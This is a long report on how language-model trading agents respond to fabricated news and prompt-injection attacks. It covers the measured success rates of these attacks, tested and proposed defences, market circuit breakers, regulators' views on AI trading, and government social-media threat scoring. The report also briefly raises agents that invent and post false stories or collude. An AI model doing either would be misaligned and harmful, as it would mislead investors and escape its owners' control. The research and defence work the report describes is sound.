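Wang and Saxena, of Texas A&M University, ran the most detailed test of how such an agent responds to fabricated news. They used a simulator with historical prices for 15 American companies, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil, and collected about 10,000 decisions. For each company, they recorded the agent's decision on the normal news, then added one made-up item and reran the agent ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

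Researchers have compared two kinds of attack on trading agents built on language models. A prompt injection is an attempt to override the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. A fabricated-news attack supplies the agent with false but ordinary-looking news and leaves its instructions alone.

| Added text | Runs in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| A single false fact | 79.1% |
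| An invented panel of price indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that seem to agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim about the mood of the market | 50.7% |
| **All fabricated news** (3,750 runs) | **61.7%** |
| **Attempts to override instructions** (3,000 runs) | **13.8%** |

The gap makes sense because an override conflicts with the agent's instructions, while acting on a report of bad news follows them. One of the four types of override relied on tools that this agent didn't have, and excluding it raises the override figure to 16.2%.

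In 150 control runs with no added text, the decision never changed, so random variation in the model's replies doesn't explain the results. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this control can't rule out that adding any block of text, whatever its content, affects the decision. Another of their tests suggests that such an effect is small, because the agent changed its decision in only 7% of runs when they showed it false news that named a different company.

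Two false reports about company executives changed the agent's decision for all 15 companies in every repetition. But the success rate of fabricated news ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a smaller test on five companies, the average success rate was 70% when the owner told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when the owner told it to trade conservatively.

The agent usually moved in the direction of the news. In a separate test of 22 kinds of event, the agent changed its decision in 543 of 990 runs, and 474 of those changes matched the direction of the false report. In another 60, the agent responded to bad news by cancelling a purchase without selling anything.

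But the experiment can't show whether a false report would make an agent sell shares it would otherwise have kept, which is what a repeat of the 2013 fall would require. In the main test the agent owned no shares, so a decision to sell meant selling short, which Interactive Brokers' partition doesn't support. Wang and Saxena also tried giving the agent some shares, but it then planned to sell them even without false news, so false news changed nothing. This limitation doesn't apply to false good news, because an agent with cash can always buy.

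A single false item also had little effect on the agent's own wealth. Over two months of simulated trading in six companies, one false item raised the final value of a $10,000 account by an average of $30 if it was good news and $125 if it was bad. Repeated false good news raised it by an average of $1,309, mostly because one company's shares happened to soar, while repeated false bad news cost it $309. These figures depend on what prices did afterwards, so the size of the trades is more informative. Each item of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, or 80% of its buying power, half of which was borrowed.

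### Larger models and other vendors

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five companies and three runs of each combination.

| Model | False fact | Invented indicators | Sources that seem to agree | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

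GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators, presumably because the prompt also contained the real ones, but it had nothing to compare a false fact with. GPT-5, a model that reasons at length before answering, had almost the same overall average as GPT-4o, and the paper concludes that reasoning is no defence. That is a bit too pessimistic, since false facts succeeded less than half as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o. But each figure for false facts comes from only 30 runs, and the invented indicators still succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the cheapest model. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

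Another test covered four models from three companies. It used the 12 false items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't measure how often an average false item changes a decision. When the false item appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, it changed the decision in 60% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 70% with GPT-4.1-mini, 72% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 46% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

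Claude had scored 0% when the researchers placed the same items at the end of the feed and labelled them as adversarial. It would therefore have appeared immune in a safety test that used only labelled items. Most of Wang and Saxena's main results also come from labelled items, so they may understate the danger.

### Other experiments with false news

Other researchers have found smaller effects, mostly with different attacks and stricter definitions of success. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered one day of headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text that a human reader wouldn't notice. *TradeTrap* (2025) covers invented news and social media posts. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) describes false news that software refines using the agent's responses. One of its methods keeps every fact in a story and changes only the tone, which a fact-checker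 would struggle to catch.

Two more studies tested teams of agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced a tenth of the articles that a news analyst received, using data on Bitcoin and four technology shares from the first quarter of 2026. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) examines the effect of feeding an analyst harmless-looking social media posts. Some team structures weakened the effect, according to Wang and Saxena's summary, which gives no figures. Wang and Saxena's paper is also the source for the Rizvani and AutoRedTrader results below.

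| Study | Effect of false text |
|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues | Up to 17.7 percentage points off annual returns |
| *TradeTrap* | Calmar ratio, which is annual return divided by the largest fall in value, down from 59.91 to 17.59 |
| *AutoRedTrader* | 26.67% of attacks succeeded, on Bitcoin data |
| Na and colleagues | 21.8% of possible decisions changed to "sell", 19.1% to "buy" |
| Wang and Saxena | 61.7% of decisions changed in any way |

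These numbers can't be ranked against one another. The 17.7 points are a maximum rather than an average, and a Calmar ratio near 60 suggests a very short test, which here lasted a month. Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the exact decision the attacker wanted, and 90% of their articles were genuine. Raising the share of false articles to 80% increased the success rate for "buy" from 19.1% to only 30.6%.

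Na and colleagues also found that the typical successful attack cost a simulated $100,000 account nothing. The account couldn't sell short, so a changed decision often led to no trade, such as when the agent chose to sell shares it didn't own. This adds to the doubt about how many of Wang and Saxena's changed decisions would lead to real sales.

### Why a text filter fails

Software that screens news items can't block every false one if it checks only the text. A false report that police have arrested Marlow's chief executive can read exactly like a true one, and so can an invented recall headline.

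Bayes' rule makes this precise. When a filter flags an item, the odds that it is false become

*odds before* × (*share of false items flagged* / *share of true items flagged*).

If true and false reports look the same to a filter, it flags the same share of each, and the flag adds no information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 urgent reports are false. A filter that flags half of the false ones also flags half of the 980 true ones. Of the 500 flagged reports, 10 are false, which is 2%, the same share as among all 1,000 reports.

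Wang and Saxena support this argument by varying the wording of one false report that had always changed the agent's decision. When they removed either its named source or its urgent tone, the report never changed the decision, although its claim was the same. The agent was responding to marks of credibility that genuine breaking news also has, so a filter that blocked reports with those marks would block true reports too. The evidence is thin, since they tested each wording five times on one company.

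They also didn't test a filter on real hoaxes. Filters may still catch careless fakes through small errors, such as the odd capital letter that could have exposed the 2013 tweet. Filters are also useful against attempts to override an agent's instructions, because such text looks quite different from news.

### Defences that researchers have tested

Splitting the work among several agents helps in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements, each on eight companies. In a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In a star, three analysts write separate assessments, an aggregator combines them, and the trader acts on the summary. In a debate, three analysts discuss for two rounds, and then the trader reads the whole discussion.

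| Arrangement | Decisions changed | Measured against the team's own normal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run, so none of the teams removed it. In the star arrangement, the aggregator hedged its summary, and the trader usually declined to act on it. The paper suggests that debate failed because the analysts repeated the story to one another until they seemed to agree.

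The star's 9% may come with a hidden drawback. All three of its analysts read the same feed, and the real price indicators wouldn't yet reflect news of an arrest, whether true or false. By the paper's own argument about text filters, the star should therefore ignore most true breaking news as well. The paper's finding that the star wrongly blocks almost nothing comes from tests on ordinary news. Ignoring breaking news would suit someone saving for retirement, who loses little by reacting a day later, but not a trader who makes money in the first minute.

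The advantage of an aggregator also seems to depend on the model and the direction of the attack. In tests by Na and colleagues with GPT-4.1, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded 5.6% of the time when an aggregator combined three analysts' reports and 0.7% when the analysts took a majority vote. False news meant to cause a purchase succeeded more often with the vote (44.2%) than with the aggregator (23.6%). On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one unaffected analyst was already voting to buy, so the misled analyst's vote completed a majority. With Alibaba's Qwen3 model, false news caused a purchase 66.7% of the time even with an aggregator.

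None of these arrangements helps much if an intruder reaches the agent that makes the final decision. Na and colleagues added text to that agent's input and got the decision they wanted at least 95% of the time, though the attack requires access to the system, not just a social media account.

Another option is to accept news only from approved publishers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests this on models that forecast events rather than trade. Five fabricated articles reversed 74% of the forecasts they could have reversed. In one case, the model's probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%. A list of approved publishers cut the reversals to 14%, but the figure was 77% when the false articles carried an approved publisher's name. The protection a list provides therefore depends on how well the system verifies who published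 each article.

### Defences that remain proposals

Wang and Saxena also propose several defences they didn't test, including requiring confirmation from independent sources. Their earlier review, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), examined 15 academic trading agents and found none that both verified where news came from and checked it against other outlets. Independence is hard to establish quickly. During the false tariff rally of April 2025, a program could have counted CNBC, Reuters and several X accounts as separate sources, although they were repeating one headline.

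An agent could act only on statements that carry a company's digital signature or appear in the SEC's database of company filings. This would stop someone impersonating Marlow, but it wouldn't ensure that a statement is true. A hacker who stole the signing key could still issue a false statement, much as hackers did through the SEC's X account in 2024. The agent would also miss true rumours, since they are unsigned.

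A limit on position size reduces the loss from a false report without requiring anyone to judge whether the report is true. Suppose an agent with $20,000 may trade no more than 10% of it on a single unverified report. A false story then leads to a $2,000 purchase instead of a $16,000 one, and if the price later falls by 1%, the loss is $20 instead of $160. The limit reduces profits on true reports by the same proportion. Retail brokers already restrict an agent to a separate account, which caps the total at risk but not the amount per report.

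### Would many agents trade together?

Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents built on the same few models and reading the same feeds would react to a false post together. They infer this from tests that ran one agent at a time on historical prices, which the agent's orders couldn't change.

If the inference is right, the amounts grow quickly. Suppose 10,000 agents each trade $16,000. If their mistakes are unrelated and each agent is as likely to buy as to sell, most of the trades cancel out. The typical imbalance grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it is about 100 × $16,000, or $1.6 million. If one headline makes them all buy, the imbalance is $160 million.

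Even a $16,000 trade is small for the whole American market. About 256,000 agents would each have to sell that much at once to match the $4.1 billion futures sale of May 2010. A thinly traded company is much more exposed. In the invented order book from earlier, sellers offered 1,400 shares at up to $20.04, and two agents spending $16,000 each would buy them all.

Real agents may be less uniform. Wang and Saxena's own results varied greatly with the company and the owner's instructions. Some owners approve each order by hand, which would spread the trades over minutes or hours. An agent that runs only when its owner asks can't react within seconds.

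*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) provides some measured evidence of agents selling together, though apparently because of prices rather than news. In a simulation of the market fall of early 2020, agents that read headlines reduced shares from 90% of their holdings to 11%, while agents that saw no headlines reduced them from 95% to 8%. Seeing headlines raised the rate of selling for shares with bad news by only 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. This doesn't contradict Wang and Saxena, because real headlines are usually less dramatic than an invented arrest. But it suggests that many agents could join a fall without reading the false post that started it, adding to the feedback that produces flash crashes.

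These simulated agents couldn't affect prices either. Measuring herding properly would require a simulated market in which each agent's orders change what the others see, or records from real accounts. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers keep agents' trades in separate accounts or partitions, so the two brokers could count how many agents bought the same stock in the minute after a false post.

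## Trading halts, order limits and supervision

Position limits inside a trading agent mainly protect its owner. Exchanges, brokers and regulators apply other controls to orders from both people and programs. Nearly all of these controls respond to prices or order sizes, and almost none requires anyone to check whether a headline is true.

### Automatic halts in US markets

The table shows the main automatic halts. The market-wide rules come from the SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers*, the single-share rules from the LULD Plan's website, and the futures rules from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* and its page on *Velocity Logic*.

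| Control | Trigger | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading, for 15 minutes | An auction in each share |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | All share trading, for the rest of the day | The next day's opening auctions |
| Price band for one share | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share, for 5 minutes or sometimes 10 | An auction on the share's main exchange |
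| Futures pause | A very fast move up or down | Trades in that contract, for a few seconds | Waiting orders set a new opening price |
| Overnight futures pause | S&P 500 futures move 3.5% within an hour | Trades in those futures, for two minutes | Waiting orders set a new opening price |

The 7% threshold can halt trading only once a day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), so trading continues if the index recovers and then falls past the threshold again. S&P 500 futures stop trading whenever the whole stock market does. Futures on the Dow, Nasdaq-100 and Russell 2000 indexes reopen ten minutes after the halt begins, according to CME Group's *U.S.-Based Equity Index Futures Price Limits*, so share traders can watch futures prices for five minutes before the stock market reopens.

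The market-wide rules would not have helped in April 2013, when the false report about the White House lowered share prices by just under 1%. Trading stops only after a fall of at least 7%. The crash of 6 May 2010 would trigger a halt today, because the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its low, but the rule at the time required a 10% fall in the Dow. The current rules halted trading on four days in March 2020, when prices fell on real news about the pandemic.

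No market-wide halt was triggered on 7 April 2025, the day of the false tariff headline. The S&P 500 was down 4.7% at its lowest that morning, short of the threshold, and the rally that followed could not trigger a halt because only falls count. The reversal after the rally was not close to triggering one either, since the index would have had to drop 10% from its peak, which was 3.4% above the previous close. The Korean exchange suspended program trading for five minutes that day, but this was a response to the real tariffs and came hours before the false headline.

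### Price bands for single shares

The SEC approved the price bands on 31 May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. For most of the day, the bands for large companies' shares extend 5% above and below a reference price, and those for most other shares extend 10%. The reference price is usually the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, according to an NYSE fact sheet.

Suppose Marlow Motors has a reference price of $20.00 and a 5% band, so its shares can trade only between $19.00 and $21.00. If the best ask falls to $19.00, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if buyers take or sellers withdraw all the shares offered at that price before the countdown ends. Otherwise the main exchange pauses trading. The 1,000-share sale that "walked the book" in the earlier example lowered the best bid by only half a percent, far too little to start the countdown.

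Since the reference price follows the market, the bands respond to the speed of a move more than its size. A share that falls 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it could lose 18% in twenty minutes without a pause. On the morning of the false tariff rally, the S&P 500 rose about 8.5% from its low to its peak. Even if it had made that whole rise steadily in ten minutes, a typical share would have been only about 2% above its reference price. Trading in more volatile shares may well have paused.

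The bands would have helped United Airlines' shareholders much more in September 2008. With a 10% band, a sudden fall from $12 would have triggered the first pause near $10.80. If each pause had allowed a further 10% fall, the price would have reached $3 only after about 13 pauses totalling over an hour, which would have given United time to deny the bankruptcy.

An exchange can also halt a company's shares while the company prepares an announcement or responds to a rumour. Of the exchange's controls, this comes closest to checking the news, because staff can ask the company whether a report is true. But someone has to notice the problem in time, and Nasdaq halted United's shares only after they had fallen 76%. This control is also little use against a false report about the White House, because the report affects thousands of companies that know no more about it than anyone else.

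### Pauses of a few seconds

The futures exchange's fastest control, Velocity Logic, detects large price moves over very short periods. During a pause, traders can still change their orders but nothing trades, as in the five-second pause of May 2010. The exchange's software calculates the price at which trading would reopen and checks whether it is within a widened range. If it isn't, the pause continues for another interval, up to a maximum number of intervals, according to a second CME Group page on the system.

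Unlike the market-wide halts, these pauses also apply to rises. On 13 December 2022, Nasdaq-100 futures jumped when official figures showed lower inflation than expected. *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (Hartle, 2023) points out a minute with no trades on the price chart. The figures were correct, so the pause delayed a justified rise. No price-based control can avoid this, because a price chart doesn't show whether the news behind a rise is true.

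A pause of a few seconds gives new buyers or sellers time to place orders, but it is rarely long enough to find out what happened. A five-minute pause would have covered the two minutes or so before the first denial in April 2013, but not the 15 minutes before the SEC's chairman denied the false bitcoin announcement.

### Order limits and shut-off switches

Trading halts take effect after prices have moved, but a broker's limits can stop an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker that gives anyone access to an exchange to have automatic controls. These must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake, and accidental duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

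Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, for its runaway software in 2012. Knight had a $2 million limit for the account in which the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. It paid a $12 million penalty, much less than its trading loss.

The EU's rules are more specific. A firm that uses algorithmic trading must reject orders priced too far from the market price, and must cap the value of each order, the number of shares in it, and the number of messages its software sends. It must also have a "kill functionality", which cancels all its unfilled orders at once. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after a large price move, but each sets its own triggers. The EU has no counterpart to the American market-wide halt.

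Order limits can block only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and entered a sale of $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices in several European countries briefly dropped. In 2024 British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million, partly because no control had rejected the whole order.

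These limits are better at catching mistakes like this than at catching reactions to false news. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a typical item of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, an order that no broker's software would flag. Fifty firms could also each sell 1,000 Marlow shares on the same false headline without exceeding any limit, because each firm's controls count only its own orders.

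### Cancelling trades afterwards

US exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, those with an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares. One side of the trade normally has to request this within 30 minutes. The usual test is how far the price was from the last trade before the error. During normal hours the threshold is 10% for stocks priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones, with wider thresholds when many stocks are affected. But since October 2022, exchanges have generally let trades stand if they took place inside the price bands.

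Cancelling trades is useful when the price bands fail. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, which had been trading above $600,000, appear at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

A sale prompted by a false headline is different, because both sides meant to trade at that price. Cancelling such trades would also discourage the buyers who stop a crash. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 Marlow shares at $17 in a panic and sells them at $20 a minute later. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own. If it buys them at $20.50, it loses $500 instead of making $3,000. Trading firms told regulators that they withdrew on 6 May 2010 partly because they feared such cancellations. Clear thresholds fixed in advance reduce this risk, but the exchanges had none as precise as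 today's that afternoon.

### When halts make things worse

On 24 August 2015, after share prices fell heavily in Asia, the S&P 500 opened about 5% lower. There was no market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in individual securities that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

Market makers normally keep a fund's price near the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in many holdings had not yet opened or had paused, so market makers could not value them reliably or sell them. Vanguard's consumer staples fund fell 32%, while the shares it held fell about 9%.

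The bands also slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $46 a share, but it reopens at $34. A 10% band initially caps its price at $37.40. If each pause lets the price rise another 10%, it needs three pauses, or at least 15 minutes, to return to $46. Meanwhile, sellers receive far less than their shares are worth. Exchanges have since changed their reopening auctions so that a pause continues until the waiting orders can trade within limits that widen every five minutes.

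The prospect of a halt can also speed up a fall. An investor who must raise cash today may sell while the index is down 6%, for fear that a halt at 7% will prevent the sale. Economists call this the magnet effect. As the price approaches the threshold, the effect raises *f*, the further selling that each 1% fall triggers in the formula for a self-reinforcing crash.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this idea. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it took a minute or two, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two thresholds were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The American thresholds are six points apart, and in March 2020 the market never reached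 13% after a halt at 7%. But four days in one crisis are too little evidence that the wider gap was the reason.

Studies of single shares give mixed results. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan exchange accelerated towards their upper daily limits, but found weaker evidence of this for the lower limits. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such rush in Spain, where reaching a limit triggered a short auction. A brief pause that ends in an auction therefore seems less likely to cause a rush than a long closure.

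There is less evidence that halts help. The five-second pause in May 2010 came just before the recovery, while the pause in sterling futures in October 2016 seems to have made the pound's fall worse. In December 2018 several ten-second pauses interrupted a drop in share futures. The exchange said they had prevented harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. The exchange also rejected market orders during the pauses, including many that execution algorithms had sent as pieces of larger sell orders.

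### When a false post is illegal

Under the main American rule against securities fraud, a false post is illegal if it is important to investors, is connected with buying or selling securities, and comes from someone who knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The person doesn't have to profit or even trade.

In January 2013 James Craig, a Scottish trader, set up Twitter accounts that imitated two well-known research firms and posted that two companies were under investigation. One company's shares fell 28% and the other's fell 16%. Craig traded in both. Prosecutors said he made less than $100, but the SEC still charged him with fraud in 2015.

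CNBC's staff and the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account appear to have made honest mistakes with the tariff headline, and honest mistakes don't meet this test. American courts generally call conduct reckless only when it is an extreme departure from ordinary care. If the account's owner had bought shares before posting a story he knew was false, his conduct could meet the test.

EU law is stricter about rumours than US law. It prohibits people from spreading false or misleading information, including rumours, if they knew "or ought to have known" that it was false, though it judges journalists by the standards of their profession. An experienced trader who passes on an unsourced story therefore runs a greater legal risk in Frankfurt than in New York.

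Hackers have usually committed other crimes that are easier to prove. Eric Council, who helped take over the SEC's X account in 2024, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity theft and fraud, and received 14 months in prison.

Intent becomes harder to establish if a trading agent invents and posts the false story itself. Hall (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities law often assumes an identifiable person made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. An owner who told an agent only to make money might truthfully say they never planned the post.

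### What supervisors say about AI trading

The rules on market access, algorithmic trading and fraud apply whether a firm uses language models or older software. Supervisors have mostly issued warnings, research and voluntary guidance on AI agents in particular.

The Bank of England has been the most outspoken. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She also said it was unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*). She suggested that regulators look at market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for use if faulty AI models cause a crash (quoted in *Agents of Change, Indeed*, on the blog rationals).

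A kill switch for AI trading would be hard to build. EU exchanges can tell which orders come from algorithms, because firms must mark them, but the mark doesn't show whether a language model was involved. Stopping every algorithm would also remove most market makers' bids, which is roughly what happened by accident in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system still appeared limited (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). But it warned that agents working exactly as intended could respond to information in the same way, amplify volatility and leave less time for anyone to react. It said that the adequacy of system-level safeguards would need assessing as agents became more autonomous. This judgement has no legal force, and the committee's outstanding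 formal recommendations concern pensions and mortgages. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a committee member, has separately raised the possibility that trading agents could collude.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures on firms' use of AI agents from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of respondents to the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of financial services, so the shares for trading could be quite different.

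The Bank is also trying to measure herding. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank told Parliament in April that its tests would look for behaviour that could amplify selloffs, and that it rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. One project, Logos, places AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers, according to Business Quarter. If the agents' trades move the simulated prices, Logos could provide evidence that Wang and Saxena's tests on historical prices could not.

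A 2024 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed correlated trading among the risks of AI. The board has since drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, on matters such as testing and incident management. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities and exchanges review their circuit breakers and margin rules (how much money traders must set aside against losses) in case AI makes prices move faster. Neither body can impose rules on trading firms.

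US regulators have sent different signals about regulating AI. Michael Selig, who chairs the CFTC, said in May 2026 that his agency may write rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it regulates (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). He said trading and advice algorithms would need guardrails, but that he didn't want to stifle innovation (*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, put more weight on flexibility in a speech that month, citing the SEC's accommodating approach to electronic trading systems in the 1990s as an example of thoughtful regulation (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

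On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats sent SEC chair Atkins a letter with 13 questions about the agents that retail brokers now allow. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether the SEC had required limits on positions and order sizes, whether it had studied agents that herd because they learned from similar data, and whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or social media rumours. They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its proposal on brokers' use of predictive software, which it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025.

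Some brokers have introduced their own limits. Customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, set caps on an agent's trade size and spending, according to WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?*. The letter doesn't bind brokers, and the lawmakers can't force the SEC to answer. They asked for a reply by 31 July, but the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by 13 August.

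## How governments use social media to assess threats

In a 2015 essay, Karppi wrote that uncertain predictions in financial markets mainly cost money, and asked readers to imagine the same uncertainty in law enforcement and other public decisions. Automated threat assessment software scores people, places or events for danger and alerts an authority. American agencies were already testing such software at the time.

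As far as the public record shows, software in the programmes described below finds or ranks posts and a person decides what to do about them, so a lot depends on how carefully that person checks. The record doesn't show a score automatically triggering a visa refusal, a police visit or an arrest, but agencies keep many of the details secret, so this may happen somewhere.

### From a post to a response

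Suppose that Dana Reed, an invented comedian, posts "I'm going to kill at the Alba Theatre tonight".

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Software picks up the post because it contains "kill" | People chose the sources and search words beforehand |
| Identify | Software links the account to a Dana Reed in Leeds, and "Alba" to a theatre there | Usually software, though an analyst may check |
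| Score | The post gets 0.91 out of 1 for danger | Software |
| Alert | An analyst receives a message because the score is above 0.9 | Software, using a threshold that people set |
| Respond | The analyst closes the case, writes a note or calls the police | A person |

The response depends on who receives the alert. A consular officer can refuse a visa, a police force can send officers to Dana Reed's home, and a military command can raise the readiness of its forces. If the software has picked the wrong Dana Reed, the police will visit someone who never wrote the post.

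Having people at every step doesn't guarantee a sensible result. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, whose flight from an English airport was at risk from snow, joked on Twitter about blowing the airport "sky high". A manager there found the post through a search several days later. A colleague responsible for security judged the threat not credible but passed it to the airport police anyway, because that was the usual practice. The airport police took no action themselves but passed it to the regional force, which arrested Chambers. A court convicted him, and he won his appeal only in 2012. No software scored the post, but the people who received it each found it safer to pass it on than to ignore it.

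Software contributed more directly to an arrest in October 2017. A Palestinian building worker had posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him within hours.

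### What governments have proposed and built

The programmes below are American, and the table gives the latest known status of each.

| Programme | Intended response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS, forecasts of political crises | Briefings for military planners | Used for years; its public data series ended in 2023 |
| EMBERS, forecasts of protests | Emails meant for intelligence analysts | Tested from 2012 |
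| Extreme Vetting Initiative | Deportation investigations and visa refusals | Automated scoring dropped in 2018 |
| Night Fury, risk scores for accounts | Lists of accounts sent to the Department of Homeland Security | Dropped in 2019 |
| Tools to detect mass shooters | Not specified | Proposed in 2019 |
| Review of visa applicants' profiles | Visa refusal | In use, and extended in October 2026 |
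| Account names on immigration forms | Refusal of asylum, citizenship or other benefits | Approved in February 2026 |
| Compulsory account names for visa-free visitors | Refusal of permission to travel | Proposed; still optional on 3 December 2026 |

### Forecasting protests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began ICEWS in 2007. The system turns news reports into records of who did what to whom, and uses those records to forecast events such as rebellions. It relies mainly on news, but its records became one of many inputs to EMBERS, which also used social media.

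IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes its five models. One looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another combined counts of protest words in tweets and news with exchange rates and other data. A third built its own vocabulary from recent tweets, a fourth followed topics as they spread from one Twitter user to another, and the last assumed that recent patterns of protest would continue.

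Further software removed duplicates and suppressed weak warnings. EMBERS then emailed about 40 warnings a day without a human checking them. Each gave a date, a place, a reason for the protest, the group likely to take part and a probability. IARPA used the emails to test the system, and they did not trigger any automatic response.

MITRE, an independent research organisation, scored the warnings against a list of protests that its analysts compiled from newspapers. The quality score had four parts, for date, place, type of event and group, each worth up to one point. The date part was

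1 − min(*days of error*, 7)/7.

Suppose EMBERS forecast a peaceful protest by teachers over pay, but the protest was violent and took place two days later than forecast, in another city in the same state. The warning would score 0.71 for the date, 0.67 for the place, 0.67 for the type and 1 for the group, for a total of 3.05 out of 4. Matched warnings averaged 3.11 in the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report, so a typical matched warning was about this accurate.

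In the same month, 69% of warnings matched a protest (precision), and 82% of protests matched a warning (recall). These figures are less impressive than they seem, because a warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the forecast date. Each warning could match only one protest, so the results also depended heavily on how many warnings EMBERS sent. Every protest in Brazil had a matching warning, but 55% of the warnings there matched no protest, while in Paraguay every warning matched a protest but 35% of protests had no matching warning.

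Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simpler method that generated warnings only from the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS beat this method by about 0.4 quality points under the loose matching rule, and by about 1.0 when a match also had to be within 300 kilometres. It was most useful in months of unusual unrest, such as June 2013, when protests over bus fares spread across Brazil. In ordinary months, such as November 2013, the simpler method did about as well.

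The average lead time was 8.9 days, measured from the warning to the newspaper report, so a warning could count as early even if the protest had already begun.

The event records that such systems are trained on can also be wrong, so a forecast can match the records well and still be inaccurate. In a 2016 article in *Science*, Wei Wang and three co-authors, including Ramakrishnan, compared ICEWS with GDELT, another automated database of world events, and with lists compiled by hand. The automated databases often differed on when and where protests had happened, and many of GDELT's protest records were duplicates or did not describe a protest.

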